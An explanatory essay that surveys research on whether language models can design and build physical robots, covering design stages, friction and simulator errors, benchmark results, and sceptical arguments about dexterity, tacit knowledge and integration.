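# Whether language models could design and build a physical robot, and what that would mean for safety

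## What designing and building a robot involves

A robot is a machine that moves or handles objects under the control of a program. Making one requires mechanical engineering for the body, electronics for the motors, sensors and power supply, and software to control it. Much of the design work produces text or code, including parts lists, wiring tables, control programs and even the files that describe the shapes of parts. Language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text and now usually images, also produce text and code. One view is therefore that a capable language model could design a robot's body and circuits, write its control code and get it built. The opposing view is that design is the smaller part of the work, and that most of the difficulty lies in fabricating, assembling, testing and repairing the robot. The dispute matters for AI safety because a robot gives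 an AI system, or its user, ways of acting on the world that software alone lacks.

*Can Large Language Models design a Robot?* (Stella, Della Santina and Hughes, 2022) divides the work of creating a crop-harvesting gripper with ChatGPT into two phases. In the first, a person and the model worked out a specification through conversation. In the second, the person finished the code and drawings and made the gripper. A finer division helps to show where a model's output ends and a person has to do physical work.

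### From a request to a working machine

Specification turns a request, such as one for a small robot that can drive up a ramp, into testable requirements. For example, the robot must weigh 1 kg and reach the top of a 20-degree ramp within a set time. *RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to design small robots from snap-together construction parts to specifications of this kind. Coding agents are language models that work in a loop, writing and running code, reading the result and trying again. Each robot had to cross an obstacle such as a ramp, a gap or a set of steps, reach the goal in time and stay upright there for five seconds.

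Mechanical design determines the shape and position of every part and how it joins its neighbours. Engineers record this exact geometry in CAD (computer-aided design) files. Small distances matter. Under the rules that Nehme and colleagues set, an 8-tooth gear and a 24-tooth gear belong 16 mm apart, and a checking program rejects any design that puts them more than 0.15 mm too close or 0.6 mm too far apart. For the ramp robot, we assume a flat chassis on four driven wheels, each with a radius of 3 cm.

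The choice of motors and sensors produces a short list of components with their ratings, and it rests on arithmetic. Gravity pulls the robot back down the ramp with a force of

F = m g sin θ = 1 kg × 9.81 m/s² × sin 20° ≈ 3.4 N

The wheels have to supply, between them, a torque (turning force) equal to that force times their radius:

τ = F r ≈ 3.4 N × 0.03 m ≈ 0.10 N m

Motor catalogues list a stall torque, the load at which the motor stops turning. The drive motors available to the agents in RoboBuilder stall at 0.15, 0.18 and 0.40 N m. By these figures even the smallest can push the robot up the ramp, but with little torque to spare. A simple electric motor slows roughly in proportion to its load, so if the smallest motor turns at 400 revolutions per minute unloaded, it would turn at about 130 on the ramp, and the robot would climb at about 0.4 metres per second. If the battery voltage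 then dropped by a tenth, the stall torque and the unloaded speed would each drop by a tenth, and the robot would climb about 30 per cent more slowly. A careful designer would use a bigger motor or add a reduction gear.

Circuit design produces a schematic, which shows what connects to what, and often a layout for a printed circuit board. The ramp robot needs a battery, a controller, and a driver that feeds the motors the current they draw when they start while leaving enough power for the controller. Nehme and colleagues reduce this stage to plugging ready-made units together, so an agent can satisfy their electrical rules without designing a circuit. The rules allow at most three motors per battery box and four separately timed motor outputs, and they require every lead to reach its plug.

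A parts list gives each item and its quantity, and purchasing adds suppliers, prices and delivery dates. This stage ends with the physical parts in hand. If an item is out of stock, the designer may have to revise the drawings, since a substitute motor may have different mounting holes. The agents in RoboBuilder avoided this problem because they chose from a fixed stock of 132 part types and about 3,000 pieces. Hardware planning is the general name for working out what parts a machine needs, how they fit together, how to obtain them and in what order to assemble them.

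Fabrication is making the parts that can't be bought in the right form. For a small robot, this usually means 3D printing, perhaps with some cutting and drilling. Printed holes rarely match the size in the file exactly, so Nehme and colleagues printed a test piece and adjusted the dimensions of studs, holes and sockets until the printed parts fitted the bought ones.

Assembling the parts can then reveal faults that a correct drawing doesn't show. For example, two parts may fit in their final positions, but installing the first may block the path of the second. In the median passing design from the RoboBuilder agents, earlier parts obstructed 20 insertions, according to an analysis of the assembly order. At the measured pace of 43 seconds per piece, a person needed about 80 minutes to assemble the design's 114 pieces.

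The control code determines what the motors do and when. In RoboBuilder it was a list of at most 200 timed commands, each setting a motor to one of a few speeds or to brake. The body and code depend on each other. Larger wheels, for example, cover the same distance in less motor time. Engineers call developing the two together co-design.

Testing shows either that the robot meets the specification or why it does not. Nehme and colleagues allowed about 30 minutes per robot and course for repairing broken parts, resetting the course and filming. When a robot failed, the agent that had designed it watched the video and had to decide whether the fault lay in the design, the simulation or the way people had built the robot. That diagnosis determines which stage to return to, so a real project goes through the stages several times.

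### A wrong guess about friction

Torque turns the ramp robot's wheels, but only friction between tyre and ramp moves it forward. The grip available is the friction coefficient μ times the force pressing the tyres onto the surface, which on a slope is m g cos θ. The robot climbs only if

μ m g cos θ ≥ m g sin θ, and so μ ≥ tan 20° ≈ 0.36

The mass cancels, so making the robot lighter does not help. The figure also assumes that all the weight rests on driven wheels. If they carry only half, the requirement doubles to about 0.73.

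A designer who doesn't have the real ramp needs another source for μ, the coefficient of friction. *Further Applications of Newton's Laws*, a physics textbook chapter from the University of Central Florida, lists 1.0 for rubber on dry concrete and 0.7 on wet concrete, with a warning that such values are approximate. A simple way to measure μ is to raise one end of a board until the object on it slides, then take the tangent of the board's angle. Malieckal and Kneifa did this with a sample of rubber, which slid at about 40 degrees. Nehme and colleagues did it with a small reference car on one of their course boards, and the car slid at 23 degrees in one orientation and 15 in another.

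| Source of the friction value | μ | Steepest slope it allows | Ramp robot at 20° |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCF, rubber on dry concrete | 1.0 | 45° | climbs |
| Malieckal and Kneifa, rubber sample | 0.84 | 40° | climbs |
| UCF, rubber on wet concrete | 0.7 | 35° | climbs |
| Nehme and colleagues, car on course board, better orientation | 0.42 | 23° | climbs, barely |
| Nehme and colleagues, car on course board, worse orientation | 0.27 | 15° | slides |

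With a textbook value for friction, the design passes easily. On a board like the one in the last row, the tyres can push with only about 2.5 N of the 3.4 N required, and the robot slides backwards with its wheels turning. A stronger motor would only spin the wheels faster. Checking the drawings would not reveal the fault, because the force, the torque and the wiring are all correct, and the wrong number is the friction between the tyres and the ramp.

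### Simulators, the reality gap and control

A designer could have first tried the ramp robot in a simulator, a program that predicts how a machine would move and fail. Simulators repeat calculations like those above many times per simulated second, for every part and every contact. They are fast, and no hardware gets broken. But someone has to supply the friction coefficient, and if they enter 1.0, the simulated robot will climb the ramp even if the real one would slip.

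Friction is one of many such inputs. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual sources of error in simulation. Most simulators treat parts as perfectly rigid, but real frames bend and gears have play between their teeth. Contact between surfaces is hard to model. Few simulators include wear, heat or the battery, although a drop in voltage weakens every motor. Nehme and colleagues first assumed, from public data, that a pin joint would resist a twist of 24.5 N mm, but when they tested one by hanging weights from it, it held about 4.5 N mm.

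Engineers call the resulting mismatch the reality gap. Nehme and colleagues define it strictly, as the probability that a built robot fails given that its design passed in the simulator. They write this as Pr[Y = 0 | V = 1], where V = 1 means the design passed and Y = 0 means the robot failed. If ten designs pass in simulation and four of them fail once built, the gap is 40 per cent. The measure leaves out good designs that the simulator wrongly rejected, since nobody builds those. Aljalbout and colleagues use the term more loosely, for the difference between the simulated and the real environment, and use "performance gap" for the difference in how well the same control program does in each. They say a program can transfer from an imperfect simulator to a real robot if it tolerates the simulator's remaining errors.

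Simulator errors are a bigger problem for an automatic search than for a human designer with a few sketches. A program that tries thousands of candidates and keeps the best-scoring ones will tend to select designs that score well because of the simulator's mistakes, such as a robot that depends on more grip than any real tyre has.

One remedy is to add random noise to the simulator, so that a controller cannot rely on exact values. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested the roboticist Rodney Brooks's view that programs developed on simulated robots would almost certainly fail on real ones. They evolved control programs for a wheeled robot 5.8 cm across, which had to avoid obstacles or drive towards a lamp. Their simulators had either no noise in the sensors and motors, as much as the real robot showed, or double that amount. By their own scoring, simulated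 and real behaviour agreed best when the noise was realistic. However, their robot had very accurate motors, and they thought it was probably far easier to simulate than many others. Nehme and colleagues apply a similar test to whole designs, which must also pass with the start shifted by 1 mm and with the commands 50 milliseconds late.

The other main defence is to have the robot correct its actions while it runs. Under open-loop control, the robot carries out a fixed sequence of commands, such as driving forward at full power for three seconds and then stopping, without measuring the result. Under closed-loop control, sensors measure the effect of the last command and the program adjusts the next one. *Fundamental Characteristics of Feedback Mechanisms* (Antsaklis, 2011) gives uncertainty about the machine as the reason for preferring closed-loop control. A ramp robot with a speed sensor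 on its wheels could detect that a weak battery had slowed it and raise the power. However, FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the companion page to a control-engineering textbook, warns that badly designed feedback can make a system unstable and that feedback carries sensor noise into the machine's movements.

Feedback also cannot make up for inadequate hardware. On the slippery board, the wheel sensor would show a normal speed while the robot slid downhill. A camera or motion sensor would detect the slide, and the program could then reduce power or steer toward a patch with better grip, but it could not raise the friction coefficient. All the robots in RoboBuilder ran open loop, without feedback, so their bodies had to work despite any variation in battery, grip and starting position.

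### Evolved robots before language models

Automatic robot design is older than language models. Lipson and Pollack (2000), in *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms*, began with 200 empty designs in a simulator and let a program randomly add, change and remove three kinds of building block: bars, motors that lengthen or shorten a bar, and artificial neurons that drive the motors. The robots had no sensors. The program scored each design by how far its centre of mass travelled over 12 cycles of its neural network, then copied the better designs with further changes and let the copies replace others in the population. After 300 to 600 generations, or roughly 100,000 simulated trials, it produced machines that crawled by ratcheting, dragging or pushing themselves along. Body and controller evolved together, which makes this an early case of co-design.

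A second program turned the winning stick figures into solid models, and a commercial 3D printer made each body in one piece over 12 to 22 hours, with the balls of the joints already inside their sockets. Lipson and Pollack built three robots. One crawled almost exactly as far as its simulated version, 38.4 cm against 38.5 cm after correction for scale. The other two moved only 22.5 cm against a predicted 59.6 cm, and 23.4 cm against a predicted 85.1 cm. Both moved in the way the simulator had predicted, but their limbs slipped on the floor, and Lipson and Pollack attributed the shortfall to an unrealistic friction model. The ramp robot had the same fault as these two, whose designs no person had drawn.

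Lipson and Pollack report that people only snapped in the motors and told the simulation what kinds of object the printer could make. That fairly describes the steps between the start of the search and a crawling robot, and it was remarkably little human work for the time. People had so little to do partly because so much had been done beforehand. Lipson and Pollack chose the task and the score, and they drew the standard bar, joint and motor mount from which the second program assembled every body. They also selected which winners to print. The motors were standard ones and the printer was a commercial product. Of the stages above, software took over mechanical design and control code, and the printer took over fabrication and most of the assembly. People still handled specification, the choice of motor type and purchasing. The machines were also simple, with about 20 building blocks each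 and one task, crawling over a flat surface.

### Four different claims

People who say that AI could build a robot may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is only weak evidence for the others.

The most modest claim is that a model can design a robot for people to build. Researchers can test this directly by building the designs and counting how many work. Stella and colleagues did this, as did Nehme and colleagues, who assembled 135 robots by hand and judged them from video.

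Design experiments provide little evidence for the larger claim that a model can also buy the parts and direct the people who assemble them. The RoboBuilder agents never placed an order, and the assemblers were researchers who knew the project. Better evidence would come from AI systems that have dealt with real suppliers, late or wrong deliveries, and workers who needed clear instructions when a part did not fit.

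The claim that machines can also build the robot is a separate one. It depends on how reliably robots can press a pin into place, thread a cable or replace a cracked bracket, and a good design file does not guarantee that they can. Lipson and Pollack partly automated construction by printing bodies that needed almost no assembly. Nehme and colleagues list robots that build and test the designs as future work. Automating construction would matter a great deal for safety, because people who build a machine can notice what it is for and refuse to continue.

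The most ambitious claim is that machines make both the parts and the machines that make the parts. Lipson and Pollack called their combination of evolution, conversion software and printer a "primitive replicating robot", but it could not have produced its own motors, its microcontroller or another printer. Judging this claim would require looking at how factories make motors, chips and machine tools, and how much of that work people still do.

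## The view that language models can already design robots

One argument that language models can already design robots for people to build is that much engineering knowledge is recorded in manuals, textbooks and papers, and language models learn from such text. Stella, Della Santina and Hughes (2023) argue in *How can LLMs transform the robotic design process?* that a model can therefore guide a person through fields they never studied. A model can also write designs directly, because designs can take the form of text, including the files that describe a robot to a simulator. The first attempt usually contains mistakes, but another program can run it in a simulator and return the errors for the model to correct.

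### The tomato picker

Stella and colleagues ran the first test in late 2022 with what they call ChatGPT-3, the ChatGPT of that time. They tried to act like people who knew nothing about robotics. They first asked ChatGPT what main challenges humanity would face, and chose food supply from answers that included climate change and an ageing population. They then asked how robots could help agriculture and picked harvesting. They chose the crop, the robot's features and the shape of its gripper in the same way, with ChatGPT supplying the options throughout this first phase.

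ChatGPT named tomatoes as the crop most worth harvesting by robot. It suggested a round or oval gripper, slightly larger than a tomato and made of silicone or rubber so as not to crush the fruit. It recommended a Dynamixel, a commercial make of motor, with a gear or pulley to connect it to the gripper, and wrote example Python code to run the motor. Some of this advice was very general. For the pulley, for instance, ChatGPT suggested a belt, a chain or a cable without choosing between them.

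In the second phase, people finished the code and drawings, made the gripper and fixed what didn't work. Language models of the time could not produce a complete CAD model or run their own code to check it. The finished gripper picked tomatoes in a garden on the campus of EPFL, the Swiss university where two of the three researchers worked, according to *ChatGPT, Make a Robot*, an article from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. Stella and colleagues show the gripper at work but do not report how many tomatoes it attempted, dropped or damaged. The test therefore shows that a conversation with a 2022 model could lead to a working gripper, but it gives little evidence of how well the gripper worked.

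It is also hard to say how much of the design was ChatGPT's. Della Santina told ASME that the researchers were "largely the passive agent", and they never asked for a different answer. But they were trained roboticists, and they made design decisions by choosing among options. For this reason, the team began repeating the experiment with engineering students from outside robotics. Written knowledge is also biased. In EPFL's *Researchers unveil first Chat-GPT-designed robot*, Hughes points out that ChatGPT may have favoured tomatoes because people have written more about them, whether or not tomato growers need the robot most.

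Stella and colleagues distinguish three degrees of involvement for the model. It can act as the inventor, while the person follows its instructions blindly and does the technical work. It can be a partner in exploration, taking the person into unfamiliar fields where they may not recognise a wrong answer. Or it can act as a "funnel" that helps with debugging and the choice of methods, while the person remains the inventor and works within their own expertise. The tomato picker was a trial of the model as inventor. That arrangement is a problem unless something other than a person checks the design, because the people who rely on the model most are the least able to catch its errors.

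### Early systems, 2023 to 2024

Makatura and colleagues (2023), in *How can large language models help humans in design and manufacturing?*, tried GPT-4 at each stage from design to manufacture. They built a cabinet and a working quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors. Sontakke, Kumar and Ha (2026), in *RobotDesignGPT*, call the results impressive. The failures came in choosing parts. According to Wilhelm, Zhou and Napp (2026), in *Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design*, the model selected redundant components, invented some, gave wrong specifications for others and combined incompatible parts. GPT-4 is now more than three years old, so these results are out of date. Limiting a model to a fixed catalogue easily prevents invented parts, but incompatible parts have been a more persistent problem.

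Other early systems took little or none of the design from a language model. *Text2Robot* (Ringel, Charlick and colleagues, 2024) started with a text-to-3D model, which turns a short description such as "frog" into a solid shape without joints or motors. People discarded any shape that was lopsided, came in several pieces or lacked four legs. Geometry software then cut each remaining shape at the shoulders and knees, placed eight motors and made room for the battery and controller. An evolutionary search, similar in principle to Lipson and Pollack's, varied the limbs and joints and trained a walking program for each candidate.

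The generated shapes gave the search a better start. Ringel and colleagues compared 150 robots derived from these shapes with 150 from an earlier rule-based generator, and the first group learned to walk much better with the same amount of training. The team built four robots, and all four walked. Each took about a day to make and a few minutes to assemble by hand. However, people had decided in advance that every robot would have four legs with two motors each, which settled most of the questions a designer would normally face.

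RoboMorph (Qiu and colleagues, 2024) did use a language model, again inside an evolutionary search. The model proposed robots made of standard modules, and its prompt included a grammar of rules for which modules may connect. Reinforcement learning then trained a control program for each robot by trial and error. Sontakke and colleagues class RoboMorph as automated, unlike Text2Robot, which needed a person in the loop.

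### Describing a robot as text

To design a robot's whole structure, a model needs a format for writing it down, which simulators already provide. In MJCF, the file format of the simulator MuJoCo, a robot is a tree of bodies. For example, the torso may be the root, with a thigh attached to the torso and a shin attached to the thigh. Each entry gives a body's shape, its size and the joint that connects it to its parent. Once someone adds masses and motor properties, the simulator can predict how the robot will move.

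Sontakke and colleagues had GPT-4o, a 2024 model that accepts images as well as text, write MJCF files for robots that resemble animals. The model first listed the bodies and their connections. A spider needs eight legs, for example, but each leg could have two, three or more segments, so the prompt set limits on the number of parts. The model then chose a joint type, a simple shape and dimensions for each body.

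GPT-4o was bad at stating exactly where a joint should go. When the researchers asked for coordinates, parts often floated apart or overlapped. They asked instead for the direction in which the new part should grow, and ordinary code calculated the position:

joint position = c + α d

In this formula, c is the centre of the parent body, d is the direction the model chose, and α is the distance from c to the parent's surface along d. If a box-shaped torso is 20 cm long and the neck extends straight forward from its centre, α is 10 cm. The model provides knowledge of anatomy, and the code does the geometry that the model gets wrong.

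A program then drew the robot, and the model compared the drawing with a reference photograph and edited the file. Three rounds of this usually gave acceptable results. A person could then ask for changes in plain language, such as shorter legs. Sontakke and colleagues made 20 creatures, from a turtle with six joints to a crab with 30, using an average of 2.15 rounds of human feedback. Forty-four people rated how closely ten of the robots resembled the real animals, giving an average score of 2.93 out of 5. Ratings rose after the comparison with the photograph and again after the human feedback.

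All of this feedback concerned appearance. A motion planner produced a hop for the kangaroo, a run for the ostrich and a bound for the dog, but the system did not choose masses, motor torques or control settings. Some knees could bend both ways. The researchers built none of the robots. Their results show that a 2024 model could write a coherent description of a jointed body, with some help. They don't show whether it could work out the things that determine whether the ramp robot climbs, such as how much torque a motor has to supply.

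### Letting a simulator find the mistakes

*Bridging Language and Physics* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AID-SR, a system that uses feedback from physics to design continuum robots. These robots have flexible bodies, like an elephant's trunk, that bend when motors pull on cables called tendons. It is hard to tell from a description how such a body will bend or what it will touch.

The researchers first asked GPT-5 to write a complete simulation file in one attempt. Almost none of the files worked. Some contained invalid code, some described robots that collapsed or flew apart as soon as the simulation began, and some described bodies unrelated to the task.

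AID-SR divides the same job among several copies of GPT-5 with different instructions. A Designer proposes three concepts, and a Coder writes each one as a MuJoCo file. An ordinary program loads the file, runs each actuator (a motor or anything else that produces movement) and records the sensor readings. It then applies fixed rules to the readings to diagnose faults. For example, a reading that never changes may mean an actuator has no effect. The program sends the diagnosis to the Coder, which revises the file.

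Another copy then places the robot in the scene where it has to work, and the physics test runs again. A Judge checks that the design is complete and suits the task, and sends it back with criticisms if it fails either check. The system abandons a concept after eight failed rounds. A person can also comment, but Chen and colleagues left human comments out of their main results.

They generated 15 designs for each of 14 tasks and trained a controller for each design that passed the checks, using the same learning method throughout. On average 96.2 per cent of the designs were valid, meaning that they ran without failing and looked like plausible continuum robots. Only 26.7 per cent completed their task (a simple average of the published rates for each task comes to 27.6). A design cost $0.73 and took just under nine minutes, before the controller training. Success varied a great deal between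 tasks:

| Kind of task | Highest success rate | Lowest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching (3 tasks) | Pushing a button, 78.7% | Adapting to a surface, 13.3% |
| Locomotion (5 tasks) | Crossing a gap, 53.3% | Crossing obstacles, 13.3% |
| Grasping (4 tasks) | Simple grasp, 33.3% | Grasp in zero gravity, 13.3% |
| Manipulation (2 tasks) | Opening drawers, 6.7% | Brushing a wall with controlled force, 0% |

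The physics test mattered most. When Chen and colleagues removed it, none of the designs in two sample tasks were valid. Removing the Judge lowered the success rate for crawling over flat ground from 53.3 to 33.3 per cent. A round of human comments raised the rate from 53.3 to 60 per cent, or one more successful design in a batch of fifteen.

This is good evidence that a model can correct its own errors when a simulator reports them. The limits of that feedback also help explain why so few of the valid designs succeeded. The simulator reported whether a robot held together and moved but, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, gave no useful feedback on how well the robot performed its task. Some failures may also have come from the controllers, since the same general method trained all of them and may not have suited every body. The success rate therefore depends on both the quality of the bodies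 and the quality of the training.

Chen and colleagues also built three of the robots with 3D printing, and all three completed their tasks. One curls around objects to catch them, one is a three-fingered gripper, and one has six fingers that twist sideways to enclose delicate objects. The researchers chose designs that did well in simulation, from tasks where a large base left room for the motors. They say that some other designs that succeeded in simulation could not be built as drawn, because tendons passed straight through parts of the body or motors delivered more power than almost any real motor could. The three robots show that the process can produce a working robot, but not how often it does, because the researchers selected which designs to build.

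GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models appear to be better at mechanical design. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision*, gave four OpenAI models the same picture of a gorilla, the same list of movements, CAD files for suitable motors and official examples of how to assemble them. Each model designed one robot gorilla. The researchers then applied 23 checks, such as whether a printer could make the parts, whether a screwdriver could reach the screws and whether the limbs could move without colliding. The design from GPT-6 Astra, the newest model, passed 15, and GPT-5.6 Terra's passed six. GPT-5.6 Sol's, in which the forearm ran through the rear leg, passed five, and GPT-5.5's passed four.

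Each model produced only one design, so the order of the lower three means little, but the gap between them and Astra is large. People corrected the remaining faults in the design by hand and printed the parts, and the assembled gorilla walked and waved. Li and colleagues describe the robot as agent-generated, which is fair for most of its body, although nobody knows whether it would have worked without the corrections. Its electronics were all bought ready-made, so the test did not cover circuit design. Li and colleagues found the assembly examples important because they helped the model work out how motors, links and screws connect, not just where they would look right.

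### Letting an optimizer choose the parts

Wilhelm and colleagues use a model earlier in the process. Their model writes the design problem as equations, and an optimizer, a program that searches through the permitted combinations, chooses the parts. They tested this on a quadcopter and a small wheeled robot that follows a line on the floor. The parts catalogues allowed more than 77 billion combinations for the quadcopter and about 22 trillion for the line follower.

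GPT-5.5 receives the requirements and a list of the properties that the catalogues record, such as mass, price and voltage. It then writes the constraints that any acceptable design must satisfy. One for the line follower states that the motor and wheels must together be fast enough:

required speed ≤ motor revolutions per second × wheel diameter × π

For the ramp robot with its smallest motor, the right-hand side is the climbing speed of about 0.4 metres per second. If the specification required 0.5, the optimizer would reject that combination. Before the search begins, a designer reviews the equations and may add a missing requirement, such as the wheel having to fit the motor's shaft, or replace a guessed value with a measured one. The finished versions had 34 constraints for the quadcopter and 61 for the line follower. The optimizer then returns a set of Pareto-optimal designs, in which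 cost, speed or payload can improve only if one of the others gets worse.

For comparison, Wilhelm and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the same requirements and catalogues and asked it to pick the parts itself. They ran this five times for each of three goals (lowest cost, highest speed and highest payload) and for both robots, which produced 30 designs. The designs responded to the stated goal, and some looked good on cost or speed, but the researchers could not confirm that any of them was feasible. Twenty-three broke at least one constraint, with faults in several areas, including power supply, battery life and payload. The other seven remained undecided because the catalogues lacked a property needed for the check, often the power that a motor can sustain continuously.

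This is a poor result for a recent model, and it counts against the simplest version of the view, in which a person asks for a design and receives a sound one. It counts less against the version that relies on feedback, because GPT-5.5 had no access to the constraints or the optimizer and could not revise its choice. The experiment also did not include a coding agent, which could have written and run its own checks.

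Whether a design counted as feasible also depended on the equations used. An expert independently wrote a set of equations for the line follower, and only 7 of the 34 best designs under the model-assisted equations satisfied the expert's constraints. Of the expert's 69 best designs, 29 satisfied the model-assisted constraints. Most of the disagreement was over battery life, because the model-assisted equations treated only part of a battery's listed energy as usable and the expert's equations counted all of it. Wilhelm and colleagues treat neither set as correct. They did not build the robots, which might have resolved the disagreement.

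The designer's revisions also changed the outcome. Of 43 designs that were optimal under an early version of the equations, 19 broke the final constraints, and designs from the final version outperformed the other 24. Some of the later changes drew on earlier observations of physical robots. Wilhelm and colleagues conclude that a more capable model would still need such observations. Friction and losses in a particular drivetrain often have to be measured because nobody has written them down. This limits the argument from written knowledge, as did the friction on the ramp robot's board.

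### Are the designs original?

Della Santina raised a different objection to his own tomato picker. He told ASME that the design was "a kind of merging or reshuffling of known stuff", and that researchers who relied on such designs might innovate less. He would have preferred a more versatile robot that could also handle the plant or pick other fruit. In their preprint, Stella and colleagues add that a language model gives the most probable answer to a question, so if everyone consults the same models, research may drift towards the same solutions and leave others unexplored.

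Some of the later results fit this description. The robot that AID-SR designed for catching objects curls into a logarithmic spiral, and Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Wang, Freris and Wei on grasping robots of that shape. They also say most of the robots AID-SR produced were fairly simple. They find the six-fingered gripper more intriguing, although soft robots that bend into a helix already existed.

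One reply is that a design doesn't have to be original to be useful. Engineers mostly recombine known parts and mechanisms, and it helps that people already know how a familiar arrangement tends to fail. Several companies asked to buy the tomato picker, and Della Santina was confident that a robotics conference would have accepted it. He also said that ChatGPT's knowledge was not very advanced in any one area, but that matching its breadth would have taken a small team of students. Combining what several specialists know is a large part of designing a robot, even when each specialist would find their own part routine.

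Another reply is that models find solutions that other automatic methods miss. Nehme and colleagues report that their coding agents designed mechanisms that random and evolutionary search did not find with the same number of simulations. But they measured novelty against those searches, not against what human engineers have already built, and they think the agents' main advantage was prior engineering knowledge. Della Santina could accept that finding and keep his objection, which gives reason to doubt that current models will invent new kinds of robots, but much less reason to doubt that they can design an adequate robot of a familiar kind.

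## The view that design is the smaller part of the problem

Sceptics can accept most of these results and still doubt that language models are close to producing robots. They argue that the hard parts are handling objects, knowing things that nobody has written down, and making many components work together. Benchmarks from autumn 2026 also raise doubts about whether the designs themselves are mechanically sound.

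### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them "the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox. Moravec attributed it to evolution. Animals have had hundreds of millions of years to develop sight and movement, whereas deliberate reasoning, which he called "the thinnest veneer of human thought", is recent. People pick up a cup without conscious effort, so they underestimate how hard the action is to program.

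Working out the torque for the ramp robot takes two lines of arithmetic. Somebody also has to strip the wires, seat the motors squarely and notice that one wheel wobbles. Most people would barely call these skills, but a model cannot do any of them by writing text. If the paradox still holds, a model's success at the arithmetic is no sign that machines will soon manage the physical work.

However, Moravec was describing the computers of the 1980s, and some recent evidence points the other way. *RLE-Bench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 51 simulated robotics tasks. Some involve operating a robot arm in a kitchen, for instance to open a refrigerator. On one group of kitchen tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026, scored 34.4 out of 100, and GPT-6 Astra, from September, scored 80.5. On the two mechanical design tasks, the average score rose only from about 51 to 58. Between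 these two models, handling objects improved far more than designing machines, the opposite of what the paradox would suggest. But the kitchen was simulated, and in a third of these tasks the agents received the exact positions of the objects, which a real robot would have to work out from its sensors.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". A cyclist can stay upright without being able to explain how, and a written explanation would not teach a beginner to ride. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge. In 1974, the sociologist Harry Collins found a case of it in engineering when he studied laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser. None had succeeded from written descriptions alone, and those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one.

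People who build robots learn things that manuals rarely include, such as how far to tighten a screw in printed plastic before the thread strips, or how a gear sounds when it sits too close to the next one. A model that learns from manuals may never be trained on them. This challenges the argument that language models can design robots because engineering knowledge is available as text.

Skills that people cannot put into words are a more serious obstacle than facts that nobody has yet measured. Once someone measures the friction of the ramp robot's board, for example, a model can use the number, but even a person who has such a skill can't supply it as text.

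There are two good replies. The first is that if people assemble the robot, they bring the skill, and a designer can reduce how much they need. Lipson and Pollack did this by printing joints already inside their sockets. The second is that machines can learn some tacit knowledge from examples. Language models learned from text to follow grammatical rules that people use but few can state. A machine might learn to use its hands in the same way, if suitable recordings existed.

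### Brooks on touch and the cost of hardware

Rodney Brooks thinks suitable recordings do not exist. In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he criticised companies, including Figure and Tesla, that hoped to train humanoid robots mainly on video of people using their hands. Brooks has built robots for decades, including the Roomba vacuum cleaner. His company now makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in the question.

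Brooks accepts that learning from large amounts of data transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language, but he argues that in each case engineers first put the data into a form that suited human perception. Speech systems, for example, divide sound into short frames and frequency bands. That processing grew out of telephone engineering, which had established what a listener needs to hear to understand speech. Touch has no such history. In his words, "We as a species have not developed technologies to capture touch", nor to store, send or replay it.

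To show how much touch matters, he describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled and took four times as long, although she could still see the match and feel the rest of her hand. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger, and video records none of what they detect.

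Brooks adds that robot hands are inadequate. The most common type still has two parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the mid-1960s. He says nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work. He calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to do manual work as well as people, and at lower prices, within decades. He expects the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

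Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes a related argument from Brooks that digital technology became exponentially cheaper partly because its components could shrink, but a machine moving real loads cannot shrink in the same way. Brooks suggests that today's machines may be about four times larger than they need to be, so their price might eventually drop to a quarter. Physical load limits the ramp robot too, because as long as it weighs 1 kg, it needs 3.4 N to hold its place on the slope, however good the model that designed it.

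These arguments are much stronger against the claim that machines could soon build robots without people than against the claim that a model can design one, because many useful robots don't need humanlike hands. The tomato picker worked with a soft gripper, and Brooks points out that suction cups have become common for handling packages. Even for assembly, the match experiment is partly encouraging, because the woman did light the match, though it took her four times as long. That delay would make factory work uneconomical but might be acceptable for building a single machine.

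The argument about touch also depends on what data people collect. Brooks describes an MIT device that attaches a robot hand to a glove, so sensors in the robot's fingers record contact as a person guides them. He considers it progress, but still far from capturing what a person feels. Plentiful recordings of this kind would remove part of his objection.

### Why working parts can make a machine that fails

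Engineers use the word integration for making parts that work separately work together in one machine. It is hard partly because small chances of failure add up. Suppose a robot has ten subsystems, such as the battery, the motor driver, the wheels and the camera, and each works 95 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten work at once is

P = 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If each subsystem works 95 per cent of the time and failures are independent, a robot with twenty subsystems will work only 36 per cent of the time. For ten subsystems to work together 90 per cent of the time, each would have to work about 99 per cent of the time, failing about a fifth as often. A model that gets each part of a design nearly right can therefore still produce many robots that don't work.

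Real subsystems do not fail independently. A weak battery can stop the motors, the camera and the controller together, and for the same individual failure rates, a robot works more of the time when failures coincide than when they happen on different occasions. If each of the ten subsystems worked 95 per cent of the time, the robot would work 95 per cent of the time if they always failed together and 50 per cent if no two ever did.

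Those limits assume that each subsystem still works 95 per cent of the time inside the finished machine, which is often not the case. A motor and a controller may each pass tests on the workbench, but once they share a power supply, the current the motor draws as it starts may pull down the voltage and reset the controller. Testing the parts separately would not reveal this problem. With enough interactions of this kind, the robot's chance of working can fall well below 50 per cent.

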